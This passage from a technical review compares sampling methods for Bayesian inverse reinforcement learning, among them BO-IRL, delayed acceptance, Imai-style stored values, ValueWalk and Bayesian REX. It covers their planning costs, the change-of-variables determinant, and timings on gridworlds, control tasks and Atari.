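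In larger problems the two likelihoods differ. The Boltzmann likelihood takes the states as given and scores only the expert's choice of action, whereas the kernel estimate also counts how often the simulated agents reached those states. These state frequencies give the sampler extra information if the simulated agents start where the expert started, but bias the result if they start elsewhere.

Mandyam and colleagues' second argument for replacing Q* is that a likelihood based on it can produce irrational updates. They construct a case in which observation x is less likely than observation y but leads to a higher posterior probability. This doesn't by itself violate Bayes' rule, because an observation that is unlikely under one reward function can still be good evidence for it if it is even less likely under the others. The argument is stronger against the 2007 formula without its normaliser,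 which is how they write the likelihood. Once normalised over actions, the Boltzmann rule is a probability distribution, so using it in Bayes' rule gives a valid posterior for any Q*.

The number of unknowns is the more practical limitation. A training set with five values of each weight requires solving 125 planning problems for three weights, but about 9.8 million for ten. A random selection could be smaller, but then most candidate rewards would be far from any training example. Mandyam and colleagues acknowledge that kernel estimates scale poorly to many dimensions, and they consider the 100 separate rewards of a 10-by-10 grid too many to learn this way. They use a few feature weights for larger problems, including a sepsis treatment task. They report good accuracy, especially with few demonstrations. They also prove that the posterior concentrates on rewards equivalent to the expert's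 in the limit of large samples, but this does not show how many training rewards a particular problem needs.

### Choosing which rewards to solve

A program can also use its results for earlier reward functions to choose which one to plan for next. BO-IRL, a method by Balakrishnan and colleagues, does this with Bayesian optimisation. It fits a Gaussian process to the negative log-likelihoods already computed, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every untested reward function. It then plans for the reward function with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far, and updates the predictions.

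The Gaussian process needs to know which reward functions should have similar likelihoods. Ordinary distance is a poor guide, because adding 100 to every reward moves the vector a long way without changing the expert's behaviour. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead compare the expert's trajectory with M random trajectories of the same length from the same starting state:

rho(R) = exp(return of the expert's trajectory) / [sum of exp(return) over all M + 1 trajectories].

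This is a different quantity from Michini's relevance. With several demonstrations, each reward function gets a list of such numbers, which can be computed without planning, and the program measures distances between the lists. In the two-state example, suppose the expert goes from state 0 to state 1 and the only comparison trajectory stays in state 0. For gamma = 0.5, the expert's return over two steps is R0 + 0.5 R1, and the comparison trajectory's is 1.5 R0. The rewards (0,1) and (100,101) then both give rho = 0.622, so the program correctly treats them as the same.

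Potential shaping cancels less completely, because a term gamma^L Phi(last state) remains if the trajectories end in different states. For gamma = 0.95, the coefficient gamma^L is 0.46 after 15 steps and 0.006 after 100, so the projection works best with long trajectories.

The tests measured how many iterations each method needed to find a reward function whose optimal policy earned as much true reward as the expert. Each iteration of these two methods includes a full planning step.

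| Environment | BO-IRL: success rate | BO-IRL: mean iterations | Bayesian IRL: success rate | Bayesian IRL: mean iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-by-6 gridworld | 70% | 16 | 80% | 630.5 |
| Road network of Börlange, Sweden | 100% | 2 | 80% | 98 |

BO-IRL needed 39 to 49 times fewer planning steps but succeeded less often in the gridworld. In a continuous maze, it had an 80% success rate and took about 51 iterations. With a standard distance-based kernel, the success rate there fell to 20%.

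BO-IRL is a search method, not a Markov chain, so the rewards it tries are not samples from the posterior. A chain must keep sampling long after it finds one good reward function, and the comparison does not measure how many steps either method would need to describe the whole posterior. In both environments tested by Balakrishnan and colleagues, Bayesian IRL with a uniform prior concentrated near the true reward and missed other regions that fitted the demonstrations equally well, which suggests that its chain had not mixed.

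The search can also make the reward worse. In a simulated task where a robot arm reaches for a target, later iterations found rewards with a higher likelihood but a lower success rate. One of them rewarded the robot for being anywhere within a large distance of the target. It fitted the demonstrations well, but a policy trained on it did not need to reach the target. A posterior that included both this reward and one for reaching the target would at least have shown that the demonstrations were ambiguous.

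#### Using an approximation as a filter

An approximate likelihood can reduce planning without changing the posterior. Let g(R) be any fixed, cheap approximation to the posterior density, such as one based on a kernel estimate or on the predictions of a Gaussian process after its search has ended. For a symmetric proposal, the program first accepts the candidate with probability min(1, g(R')/g(R)). Only if the candidate passes does it plan, and it then accepts with probability

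min(1, [p(R'|D) / p(R|D)] × [g(R) / g(R')]).

Statisticians call this delayed acceptance. The second step corrects the errors of the first, so the chain still converges to the exact posterior. In the earlier example with 144 rewards and noise of 0.2, the chain accepted 23% of its proposals, so a perfect approximation would let it avoid planning for the other 77%. A poor approximation would save less and could also slow the chain by rejecting good candidates at the first step. The method must plan at least once for every move the chain makes, so it saves less than planning in advance.

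### One backup per step

Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to infer what firms or workers want from a series of decisions. These models also have a Bellman equation to solve for each candidate set of parameters, but Imai, Jain and Ching (2009), in *Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, avoid solving it fully. Each step of their Markov chain applies a single Bellman backup and reuses values computed earlier for similar parameters.

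Applied to reward vectors, the method would keep a list of recent candidates R_i and their approximate values V_i. It would handle a new candidate R' as follows.

1. Estimate the value of each state by averaging the stored values, with more weight on candidates close to R':

   Vbar(s) = [sum over i of K_h(R' - R_i) V_i(s)] / [sum over i of K_h(R' - R_i)].

2. Compute the Q-values as R'(s) + gamma × [average of Vbar over the next states], and use them in the likelihood to accept or reject R'.
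3. Store the highest Q-value in each state as the new value for R', whether or not the chain accepted it.

The bandwidth h of the kernel K_h determines how close a past candidate has to be to count. Imai and colleagues' own models also include random shocks to the payoffs, which the program has to average over.

#### Why the errors disappear

Suppose first that the reward vector never changes. The program applies a backup to the average of its recent values, and the backup multiplies the largest error by at most gamma. Newer, more accurate values replace older ones in the average, so the error shrinks towards zero.

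When the reward vector does change, the program needs enough past candidates close to each new one. Imai and colleagues restrict the parameters to a bounded region and use proposals that can reach every part of it, so the chain keeps returning to each neighbourhood. They store more values over time and shrink the bandwidth, while still dropping the oldest values. The averages then come from increasingly similar parameters, and values differ only slightly between similar parameters.

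Imai and colleagues prove that the approximate values converge to the exact ones throughout the region, and that the acceptance probabilities therefore converge too. Each step depends on the whole stored history, so the process is not a Markov chain, but its samples converge in probability to those of an exact Metropolis-Hastings chain. A sampler that merely stops planning early and starts each calculation from the previous values lacks this guarantee.

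Convergence can be slow. With a fixed reward, gamma = 0.95 and an unweighted average of the last 1,000 values, reducing the initial error by a factor of 100 takes about 45,000 steps. Ordinary value iteration takes 90 backups because it always uses the latest values. The method can still save time over a long chain, since running 90 backups at each of 45,000 steps would take about four million backups.

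The proof also requires N × h^(9J) to grow without limit, where N is the number of stored values, h the bandwidth and J the number of parameters. For the nine parameters of Imai and colleagues' basic model, a history 1,000 times as long allows the bandwidth to shrink by only about 8%. For 36 feature weights, it allows only 2%. The method may work with narrower kernels than the proof allows, but nearby past candidates become scarce as the number of parameters grows.

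#### Tests and use

Imai and colleagues tested the method on simulated firms that decide whether to enter or leave a market. In one version, each firm has its own profitability parameter, so a conventional program has to solve a separate planning problem for every firm and every simulated parameter value. Their method was about five times as fast as conventional maximum likelihood estimation, and more accurate. They also describe it as much faster than a Markov chain with full planning, with no noticeable loss of accuracy.

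They warn that averaging a long history can eventually take more computation than planning. In their tests, the program averaged the 2,000 closest of up to 3,000 stored candidates. For a gridworld with N cells, four actions and five possible successors per action, a backup takes about 20N multiplications, while averaging 2,000 stored value vectors takes 2,000N, as many as 100 backups. That is enough to solve many such problems from scratch. With a full transition table and 1,000 states, a backup takes 4 million multiplications and the average takes 2 million, so the method can save more computation there.

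In econometrics, *A Practitioner's Guide to Bayesian Estimation of Discrete Choice Dynamic Programming Models* (Ching, Imai and colleagues, 2009) explains how to use the method. *Inference in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Serially Correlated Unobserved State Variables* (Norets, 2009) combines a related sampler with an efficient algorithm for solving the planning problem. Inverse reinforcement learning researchers seem not to have adopted the idea, and neither PolicyWalk-HMC nor ValueWalk, which samples values directly, uses it. One plausible reason is that reward samplers often have one unknown per state, whereas economic models usually have a handful of parameters. The idea would be better suited to a chain over a few feature weights in a problem with dense transitions.

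### Planning requirements compared

The number of planning steps determines only part of the computation, because some methods also need fewer samples and others solve smaller planning problems. The last column gives the largest or most complex test described above.

| Method | Planning needed | Posterior | Largest problem shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance kernel with cooling (Michini and How) | One planning step per proposal, with about a tenth as many proposals | Approximate; the kernel alone is exact in principle | 225-cell grid |
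| Chain over feature weights | One planning step per proposal | Exact if the reward is linear in the features | 576 states and 36 weights, in Choi and Kim's tests |
| Joint sampling of reward and alpha (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis) | One planning step per proposal | Exact | Random MDPs and mazes |
| Subgoal sampler (Michini and How) | One planning step per distinct visited state, before sampling | Exact for the subgoal model; approximate with partial planning | 1,000,000-cell grid, with partial planning |
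| Kernel density estimate (Mandyam and colleagues) | One planning step per training reward, before sampling | Approximate | Sepsis treatment task, with feature weights |
| BO-IRL (Balakrishnan and colleagues) | One planning step per reward tried, about 2 to 51 on average | None; it is a search | Continuous maze and simulated robot arm |
| Stored values (Imai and colleagues) | One backup per chain step | Exact in the limit | Market entry and exit, with a separate parameter for each firm |

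## Can the planning step be avoided altogether?

The samplers described so far start from a reward vector and then have to find its optimal values, though some do so rarely or approximately. ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues published in 2024, instead proposes the optimal values and computes the reward vector from them in a single pass through the Bellman equation. An earlier method, Bayesian REX, needs no optimal values because it compares the total rewards of whole trajectories.

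### From values back to rewards

A program that knows only R has to solve the Bellman optimality equation for Q iteratively, but one that knows Q can simply rearrange it:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - gamma × [average over s' of max over a' of Q(s',a')].

Any list of numbers Q gives exactly one reward vector in this way, and Q is the optimal Q-function for that vector because the Bellman equation has only one solution. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) call this one-to-one match a bijection. A chain can therefore move freely through the space of Q-vectors, since each one corresponds to some reward.

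At each point, ValueWalk does the following.

1. Take a candidate vector Q.
2. Compute R with the formula above.
3. Evaluate the prior at R and multiply it by a correction factor for the change from R to Q.
4. Put Q directly into the Boltzmann likelihood.
5. Multiply the two results to get the posterior density at Q, up to a constant.

HMC with the No-U-Turn rule generates the candidates, so the program repeats these steps at every leapfrog step. The program records the matching R with each Q-vector it saves. Bajgar and colleagues prove that the recorded rewards form a valid chain for the reward posterior.

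With 144 states, four actions and a full transition table, computing R takes about 83,000 multiplications, the same as one backup of value iteration. By the earlier counts, a round of policy iteration from scratch takes about a million. A PolicyWalk-HMC leapfrog step that uses a stored inverse matrix takes about 124,000 if the old policy is still optimal.

The same rearrangement helps when the transition probabilities are unknown. Bajgar and colleagues describe a version that samples a transition table along with Q. It gives the table a prior and includes the probabilities of the observed transitions in the likelihood. For every new table, a reward sampler would have to plan again, whereas ValueWalk still applies the formula once.

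### Rewards that depend only on the state

With N states and k actions, Q has kN entries. R also has kN entries if every state-action pair has its own reward, but only N if the reward depends on the state alone. In that second case, almost every Q-vector implies different rewards for different actions in the same state. The Q-vectors that imply the same reward for every action in a state form an N-dimensional surface in a kN-dimensional space, and a random proposal has probability zero of landing on it.

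The remedy is to sample the N state values V. The formulas become

R(s) = V(s) - gamma × [max over a of the average of V(s')],

Q(s,a) = R(s) + gamma × [average of V(s')].

In the two-state example with gamma = 0.5, the agent can reach either state from both, so

R0 = V0 - 0.5 max(V0,V1) and R1 = V1 - 0.5 max(V0,V1).

At V = (1,2) the rewards are (0,1), as before. If the chain proposes V = (1.5,2), the rewards become (0.5,1), and the Q-values in state 0 are 1.5 for moving and 1.25 for staying. These are the same values that PolicyWalk computed in its first move, so under a uniform prior ValueWalk also accepts with probability 0.85. PolicyWalk's third move, which required a round of policy iteration, ends at V = (3,2.5). ValueWalk can compute R = (1.5,1) directly from this V, without using the previous optimal policy.

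A reward built from a few features has the same mismatch. If 36 weights determine the rewards of 576 states, nearly all vectors of 576 values correspond to rewards that the weights cannot produce. This may explain why *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used ValueWalk in experiments where every state had its own random reward, but PolicyWalk in a more structured environment.

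### The change-of-variables factor

The prior is a density over rewards, or probability per unit of volume. If the chain moves through Q-values instead, the program has to account for the difference in volume between corresponding sets of Q-values and rewards. If a small box of Q-vectors with volume v corresponds to a set of rewards with volume c × v, the prior probability of that set is p_R(R) × c × v. The prior density at Q is therefore c × p_R(R).

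As long as the best action in each state stays the same, the formula for R is linear:

R = (I - gamma P) Q.

Each row of P belongs to one state-action pair and contains the probabilities of the next state together with the best action there. A linear map multiplies volumes by the absolute value of its determinant, which gives

p_Q(Q) = p_R(R) × det(I - gamma P).

In V coordinates, the density includes the factor det(I - gamma P), where P is the N-by-N transition matrix of the optimal policy. This determinant is always positive because gamma is below 1. In the two-state example, when V1 is larger than V0, R0 = V0 - 0.5 V1 and R1 = 0.5 V1, so the determinant is 0.5. It is also 0.5 when V0 is larger, so in this example the factor is constant and cancels from every acceptance ratio.

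In general the determinant depends on the policy. A standard bound on eigenvalues places it between (1 - gamma)^n and (1 + gamma)^n for n values, but the upper limit is out of reach. The kN-by-kN determinant for Q equals the N-by-N determinant for the states under the optimal policy, so additional actions do not widen the range. If episodes never end, the determinant lies between

(1 - gamma)^N and 1 - gamma^N.

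To see why, suppose each action has only one possible outcome. Following the optimal policy then always leads into a closed loop of states, and the determinant is the product of 1 - gamma^L over all the loops, where L is a loop's length. The determinant is smallest when the agent stays put in every state and largest when a single loop passes through all N states. It stays within these limits when transitions are random, because it is linear in each row of P.

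### Does leaving out the determinant matter?

Bajgar and colleagues remark that omitting the determinant does not significantly change the samples in practice, but they give no figures. A sampler that omits it overweights each reward vector by a factor of 1/det(I - gamma P), so it favours rewards under which the agent has many separate places to settle.

The two-state example can show the effect if staying and moving have separate rewards in each state. This gives four rewards and four possible optimal policies. The table uses independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and equal variance, and no demonstrations.

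| Optimal policy | Determinant | Correct probability | Probability without the determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in both states | 0.25 | 13.4% | 25.9% |
| Stay in 0, move from 1 | 0.5 | 28.5% | 27.5% |
| Move from 0, stay in 1 | 0.5 | 28.5% | 27.5% |
| Move from both states | 0.75 | 29.6% | 19.1% |

Leaving out the determinant nearly doubles the probability that the agent wants to stay wherever it is. The error can be much larger with more states or a higher gamma. At gamma = 0.95 and with deterministic outcomes, each additional state where the optimal agent would stay forever multiplies the weight of a reward vector by 20.

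The remark is still plausible for problems like the nine-state gridworld, where the episode ends in the goal corner. If moves are deterministic and every optimal path ends in that corner, there are no loops and the determinant is always 1. Some sampled rewards will make the agent linger in a cell the expert never visited, but the demonstrations rule out most such loops along the expert's route. A large environment with random rewards, few demonstrations and no common end point lacks these constraints on loops.

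Including the determinant also adds computation. It can be stored while the policy stays the same, but recomputing it after a change takes about N^3/3 multiplications, as many as solving the value equations once. The determinant also makes the posterior density jump wherever the best action changes. In the table, switching one state from "stay" to "move" can double the determinant from 0.25 to 0.5. The gradient does not reflect this jump, so a path that crosses it towards lower density has its acceptance probability halved. In reward coordinates, the density has kinks at these boundaries but no jumps.

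A simple compromise would be to leave the determinant out while sampling and then weight each recorded draw by its determinant. This corrects the distribution and requires computing one determinant per recorded draw instead of one per policy change. In the table's example, the unequal weights would reduce the effective sample size by only about 11%. With many states, the weights could vary so much that a few draws dominate, but the user would see this from the weights.

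### The soft maximum

Bajgar and colleagues replace the maximum in the formula for R with a softmax average so that the formula is differentiable everywhere. Each next action a' gets a weight proportional to exp(kappa Q(s',a')), where kappa is a sharpness coefficient separate from alpha.

A small kappa distorts the rewards because the weighted average falls below the exact maximum. In the two-state example, the exact maximum at V = (1,2) is 2. Applying the same weighting to the two next-state values with kappa = 1 gives an average of 1.73, so the computed rewards are (0.13, 1.13) instead of (0,1). With kappa = 10, the error is below 0.0001. For four actions, the average falls short of the maximum by at most about 0.6/kappa. For kappa = 10 this is 0.06, which is negligible compared with a prior standard deviation of 10. Bajgar and colleagues do not report the kappa they used.

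The expression det(I - gamma P) is exact only for the hard maximum, because softmax weights change with Q and add terms to the derivative. With a softmax, the policy matrix also changes at every step, so a stored determinant cannot be reused. The softmax is not strictly necessary, since the hard maximum has an exact gradient except at ties, a property that PolicyWalk-HMC also relies on.

### Are values easier to explore than rewards?

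Reducing the computation per step would help little if the chain needed many more steps. Sampling values instead of rewards simplifies the likelihood, because a demonstrated action depends only on the Q-values in its own state, but it makes the prior harder to sample. Independent Gaussian rewards with equal spread form a round cloud, which HMC crosses easily. The corresponding values are correlated, because a high reward in one state raises the value of every state that leads to it. For the policy "move in state 0, stay in state 1", the cloud of values is 2.6 times as long as it is wide when gamma = 0.5, and 38 times when gamma = 0.95.

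Sampling values instead of rewards also leaves separate explanations separate. In the example with two prizes behind a door, the value of each prize is its reward, so the sampler has to cross the same low-density corner between "x is large" and "y is large".

In *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, Guo, Ho and Singh (2025) report difficulties with value-space posteriors in a different problem, where an agent observes rewards and has to learn which actions are best. When the agent has explored only part of the environment, infinitely many Q-vectors satisfy the Bellman equations it has seen, and the posterior can spread over a large region with non-convex contours. Guo and colleagues use HMC to move a population of samples through a series of distributions, which makes the samples less likely to collect around a single peak. They also have to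 add artificial noise when rewards are deterministic, because the set of permitted Q-vectors otherwise has zero volume. ValueWalk does not need this noise because its rewards are unknown and can be chosen to fit any Q-vector.

Changing coordinates could therefore help or hurt mixing, and only measurements on complete samplers can show which effect is larger in a given problem.

### Timings on three gridworlds

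Bajgar and colleagues first checked that ValueWalk gives the right answer. In their nine-state gridworld, the agent starts in the top left corner. The top right corner has a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and the cell between the two corners has a reward of -30. With 50 demonstration steps, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk-HMC each reached an R-hat of at most 1.01 for every reward.

They then compared ValueWalk's samples with PolicyWalk's using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. All nine p-values were above 0.2, so no reward differed significantly. However, the test is not very sensitive here. If PolicyWalk's million samples were equivalent to about 280 independent ones, as a grid spacing of 1 would imply for a poorly constrained reward, the test would usually miss a gap of less than about nine percentage points. It was also applied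 to each reward separately, so it could miss a difference in the correlations between rewards. It would probably still have detected an error as large as the one in the determinant example.

The timings cover this gridworld and two larger versions. The figures in brackets are the hours needed for 1,000 effective samples at the same rate.

| States | PolicyWalk, seconds per effective sample | PolicyWalk-HMC | ValueWalk | Speed-up from HMC | Further speed-up from sampling values |
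|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 (0.24 h) | 0.80 (0.22 h) | 0.20 (0.06 h) | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 36 | 9.00 (2.5 h) | 4.18 (1.2 h) | 0.71 (0.20 h) | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| 144 | 246.43 (68 h) | 18.44 (5.1 h) | 0.77 (0.21 h) | 13 | 24 |

At 144 states, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as the original PolicyWalk. HMC accounts for a factor of 13 and the new coordinates for a further factor of 24. Drawing 1,000 effective samples would take nearly three days with PolicyWalk, five hours with PolicyWalk-HMC and 13 minutes with ValueWalk. Replacing the grid walk with HMC therefore removes most of the waiting time, even though the change of coordinates gives the larger speedup.

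The factor of 24 combines faster steps with any change in mixing. Bajgar and colleagues do not report how many leapfrog steps each sampler took, so we can't separate the two effects. They also do not describe how the PolicyWalk programs planned, or whether they stored the inverse matrix between proposals. If delta was 1, the earlier estimate of 57,600 grid steps per effective draw implies about four milliseconds per step at 144 states. Such a step requires 83,000 multiplications, which should take well under a tenth of a millisecond on a modern processor. An optimised PolicyWalk might therefore be many times faster than the one they timed.

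ValueWalk's time per effective sample rose by only 8% between 36 and 144 states, although the arithmetic for a full transition table grows sixteenfold. Fixed software overheads probably dominated at these sizes, so the time should rise faster in much larger problems. The table covers three versions of a single task and gives one figure per case, with no measure of variation. Bajgar and colleagues also do not say whether the timed runs included the determinant. The evidence supports a large advantage for ValueWalk over these particular programs when every state has its own reward, but it does not establish that the factor of 320 holds generally.

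### Continuous states

A spacecraft's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a program can't store a separate Q-value for each state. For such problems, ValueWalk represents Q by a neural network and samples the network's weights. The likelihood works as before, with the network supplying the Q-values of the demonstrated states. To evaluate the prior, the program picks a finite set of state-action pairs and computes the reward at each one:

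R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - gamma × [average over sampled next states s' of max over a' of Q(s',a')].

(The published listing of this version omits gamma, evidently by mistake, since the equation in the text includes it.) The prior is a Gaussian process, so the rewards at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution, and nearby points are likely to have similar rewards.

If a simulator is available, it can supply the next states. Bajgar and colleagues ran most of their control experiments without one, using only the next state in the recorded trajectory. They note in their 2026 paper that this is exact when the environment is deterministic. Otherwise, the computed reward is distorted by which next state happened to occur. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0 with equal probability, and gamma is 0.95. The correct formula subtracts 4.75 from Q, but the single-sample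 version subtracts either 9.5 or 0.

The continuous version also has no determinant, because the number of network weights generally differs from the number of rewards in the prior, so the matrix of derivatives isn't square. Without this correction, the distribution over rewards depends on how the network represents Q. For example, if Q is the cube of a single weight, equal steps in the weight near zero produce very small steps in Q, so the sampler visits values near zero too often. Bajgar and colleagues describe ValueWalk as drawing from the true posterior. That is justified for the finite version with the determinant and the hard maximum, but the continuous version is an approximation even if its chain runs forever.

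#### Three control tasks

Bajgar and colleagues tested this version on CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) and Lunar Lander. They gave it between 1 and 15 expert trajectories and no simulator. The apprentice could avoid planning from the inferred reward by taking the action with the highest median Q-value across the samples. They repeated each test with five sets of trajectories and evaluated each apprentice on 300 episodes.

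Bajgar and colleagues mainly compared ValueWalk with AVRIL, the method from *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. AVRIL is a variational method, meaning it adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution, here a normal one, to approximate the posterior. It learns a single estimate of Q instead of a distribution over Q. Both methods came close to the expert's performance with 15 trajectories, but ValueWalk needed fewer. Bajgar and colleagues attribute this to the way ValueWalk represents uncertainty about Q, which should guard against overfitting when there are few demonstrations.

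Their test on 100 held-out trajectories fits that explanation. As ValueWalk received more demonstrations, it predicted the expert's actions better and with more confidence. With very few Lunar Lander trajectories, AVRIL's average log-probability for the expert's action was about -10. Choosing among the four actions at random would score -1.4, so AVRIL was confidently wrong about some of the expert's actions. The comparison does not isolate the cause, because the two methods also used different networks and priors. Bajgar and colleagues also tried AVRIL with networks the same size as ValueWalk's, and it usually did worse.

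ValueWalk used small networks, with one hidden layer of eight units for CartPole, one of 16 for Acrobot and two of 24 units each for Lunar Lander. If the Lunar Lander network takes the eight state variables as input and returns one value per action, it has 916 weights to sample.

Training took between two and 19 hours, at least 24 times as long as AVRIL, which took one to five minutes. The longer runs used an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, while those with fewer trajectories used an ordinary processor. After training, choosing an action takes less than a millisecond, so training time matters mainly when a program must infer the reward repeatedly, as in active learning.

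Bajgar and colleagues report R-hat only for the gridworld. A useful check for the control tasks would have to compare Q-values or rewards between chains, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. Without such a check, good performance on these tasks is evidence that the chain found useful Q-functions, but not that it explored the whole posterior.

### Comparing trajectories instead of actions

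Optimal values enter the posterior only through the Boltzmann likelihood, so a different likelihood can remove them from the problem. Brown and colleagues took this approach in 2020 with Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, or Bayesian REX, which they describe in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. The user supplies trajectories and says which of them are better. The probability that trajectory j ranks above trajectory i is

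exp(beta × return of j) / [exp(beta × return of i) + exp(beta × return of j)].

The return is the plain sum of the rewards along the trajectory, and beta sets how reliable the rankings are. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. In the two-state example, suppose a user prefers a trajectory that visits states 0 and 1 to one that stays in state 0 for both steps. The returns are R0 + R1 and 2 R0, so with beta = 1 the likelihood is 1 / (1 + exp(-(R1 - R0))), the same as for one observed "move" with alpha = 2.

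Brown and colleagues applied the method to Atari games, where the input is a screen image. They first trained a neural network to turn each screen into 64 features. Its training tasks included predicting the player's action from two successive screens and reconstructing the image. They then froze the network and made the reward a weighted sum of the features, so they had to sample only the 64 weights. The program adds up the features along each trajectory once, before the chain starts. For 12 trajectories, computing all the returns for a new set of weights then takes just 768 multiplications.

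#### How fast is it?

With 66 ranked pairs, Bayesian REX drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. Brown and colleagues estimate that standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would need more than ten hours on a graphics card to draw one sample, because it would have to train a game-playing agent for every candidate reward.

Bayesian REX's 100,000 samples are successive points of a random walk, so they explore much less of the posterior than 100,000 independent samples would and can't be compared directly with the effective samples in the ValueWalk table. The weight vector always has length 1, and by default a proposal adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each weight, which rotates the vector by about 0.04 radians. If the rankings barely constrained the weights and the chain accepted every proposal, successive draws would have a correlation of 0.9992, and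 the 100,000 draws would be equivalent to about 40 independent ones, or one every 7.5 seconds. Even at that rate, Bayesian REX is thousands of times faster than replanning in an Atari game. Weights that the rankings constrain more tightly need fewer steps per independent draw.

#### What does it give up?

The rankings don't show what the expert could have done instead. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning gets this information by planning, which lets it learn from every action the expert rejected. Brown and colleagues compared the standard method with Bayesian REX on 100 random 6-by-6 gridworlds with four features, where repeated planning is feasible. The table gives the average policy loss for each, with the standard method first.

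| Trajectories supplied | 2 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the standard method, ranked random ones for Bayesian REX | 0.044 / 1.779 | 0.020 / 0.019 | 0.006 / 0.006 |
| Ranked random ones for both | 3.512 / 1.796 | 2.791 / 0.026 | 3.158 / 0.006 |
| Optimal for both | 0.045 / 0.051 | 0.018 / 0.040 | 0.006 / 0.034 |

In the first row, Bayesian REX does badly with two ranked trajectories, which provide only one comparison, but it catches up when given ten. The standard method is at a disadvantage in the second row because it treats random behaviour as that of a near-perfect expert. In the third row, Bayesian REX had to make its own rankings by assuming that every expert trajectory was better than a random one, and its loss with 30 trajectories was almost six times that of the standard method. The standard method is better suited to good demonstrations and Bayesian REX to a ranked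 mixture of good and bad behaviour, so the choice between them depends on the data as well as on how much computation planning requires.

Freezing the features also limits the uncertainty that the samples can represent. If the network has not learned something the user cares about, no choice of the 64 weights can restore it, and the posterior does not show that it is missing. Brown and colleagues list good features, accurate rankings and rapid mixing among the assumptions behind their safety bounds.

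The method also does not remove planning from the whole task. To play a game with the inferred reward, Brown and colleagues still had to train an agent on 50 million frames, but only once for each reward they wanted to use, instead of once per step of the chain. The resulting agents scored higher on average than the best demonstration in all five games tested. In Breakout, the agent trained on the posterior mean averaged 391 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration.

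The likelihood has another weakness when trajectories differ in length. Adding a positive constant to every reward raises the return of longer trajectories more, so a small reward for staying alive can partly explain the rankings. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing survived for almost 100,000 steps and had a higher predicted return than any of the four policies that played, although its true score was zero. The problem was visible in the posterior samples, where the do-nothing policy's return was -1,557 at the 5th percentile, compared with 31.5 for the best of the other four. In Seaquest, the do-nothing policy looked good even at the 5th percentile until Brown and colleagues added a ranked example of it to the data.

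## How large a problem can these samplers handle, and when are they worth the cost?

At 144 states, ValueWalk needed less than a second per effective sample, while the original PolicyWalk took about four minutes. To estimate what happens at other sizes, it helps to write a sampler's running time as a product:

running time = (independent draws needed) × (density evaluations per independent draw) × (time per density evaluation).

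The number of draws depends on what the user wants to know. The other two factors increase with the number of unknown rewards, because a chain takes longer to explore more dimensions and each evaluation involves more arithmetic. The table shows which factor each method reduces.

| Method | Time per evaluation | Evaluations per independent draw | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | Lower while the stored policy stays optimal | Same as a grid walk | Same |
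| PolicyWalk-HMC | Slightly higher than a grid move | Much lower | Same |
| Feature weights | About the same, since planning is no smaller | Lower | Fewer |
| ValueWalk | Much lower, with one backup instead of planning | Lower than a grid walk; unclear against PolicyWalk-HMC | Same |
| Bayesian REX | Very low, with no planning | High, since it is a random walk | 64 weights in the Atari tests |

### From 144 states to 1,000

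PolicyWalk's time per effective sample rose 287-fold between 9 and 144 states, and 27-fold between 36 and 144. It grew in proportion to N^2.0 over the first range and N^2.4 over the second, where N is the number of states. At those rates, one effective sample would take between 3.6 and 7 hours at 1,000 states, and 400 effective samples would take two to four months. Yet in 2007 Ramachandran and Amir reported results for problems of up to 1,000 states, without giving running times.

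The program and the grid may be part of the explanation. With 1,000 states and ten grid points per reward, a reward that the demonstrations barely constrain needs about 41,000 steps per effective draw. If the program updates its values efficiently and rarely has to repair the policy, each step takes about 4 million multiplications, and an effective draw takes less than three minutes at a billion multiplications per second.

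The 2007 experiments also needed far fewer draws than a full description of the posterior would. They measured the distance between the true rewards and the estimated mean. If the true reward vector is a typical draw from the posterior, the expected squared distance to the average of n independent draws is

(1 + 1/n) × (total posterior variance).

Averaging ten draws gives a distance only about 5% larger than using the exact mean. Even at the slow rates above, ten draws would take one and a half to three days. PolicyWalk could therefore have produced useful estimates at 1,000 states from a chain far too short to measure their uncertainty, and the published curves would look almost the same as with a longer chain.

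ValueWalk should be more practical at this size. If its running time grows with the arithmetic for a full transition table, it would need about 37 seconds per effective sample at 1,000 states, or about four hours for 400 effective samples. This is a rough projection from timings on three small gridworlds, and a posterior with narrower ridges would take longer to sample.

### Is planning still the main obstacle?

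In July 2026, Katupilla and Lakshminath still said that sampling reward posteriors takes a lot of computation because each likelihood evaluation involves planning. The timings at 144 states support this explanation, since ValueWalk was 24 times as fast as PolicyWalk-HMC and the main difference between them is that ValueWalk does no planning.

But sampling is still slow without planning. The longest run in ValueWalk's control tasks took 19 hours. If this was a Lunar Lander run, which had at most 14,000 iterations including warm-up, each iteration took about five seconds. Bajgar and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on ValueWalk, describe it as computationally intensive and hard to scale to many dimensions.

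In the gridworlds in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, PolicyWalk with the No-U-Turn sampler took about five seconds for 300 iterations on a 36-cell grid with three unknown rewards, or 17 milliseconds per iteration, including planning. ValueWalk took about five minutes for 1,100 iterations on a 100-cell grid with a separate reward in each cell, or 270 milliseconds per iteration, without planning. The larger grid accounts for some of this difference, and longer leapfrog paths probably account for much of the rest.

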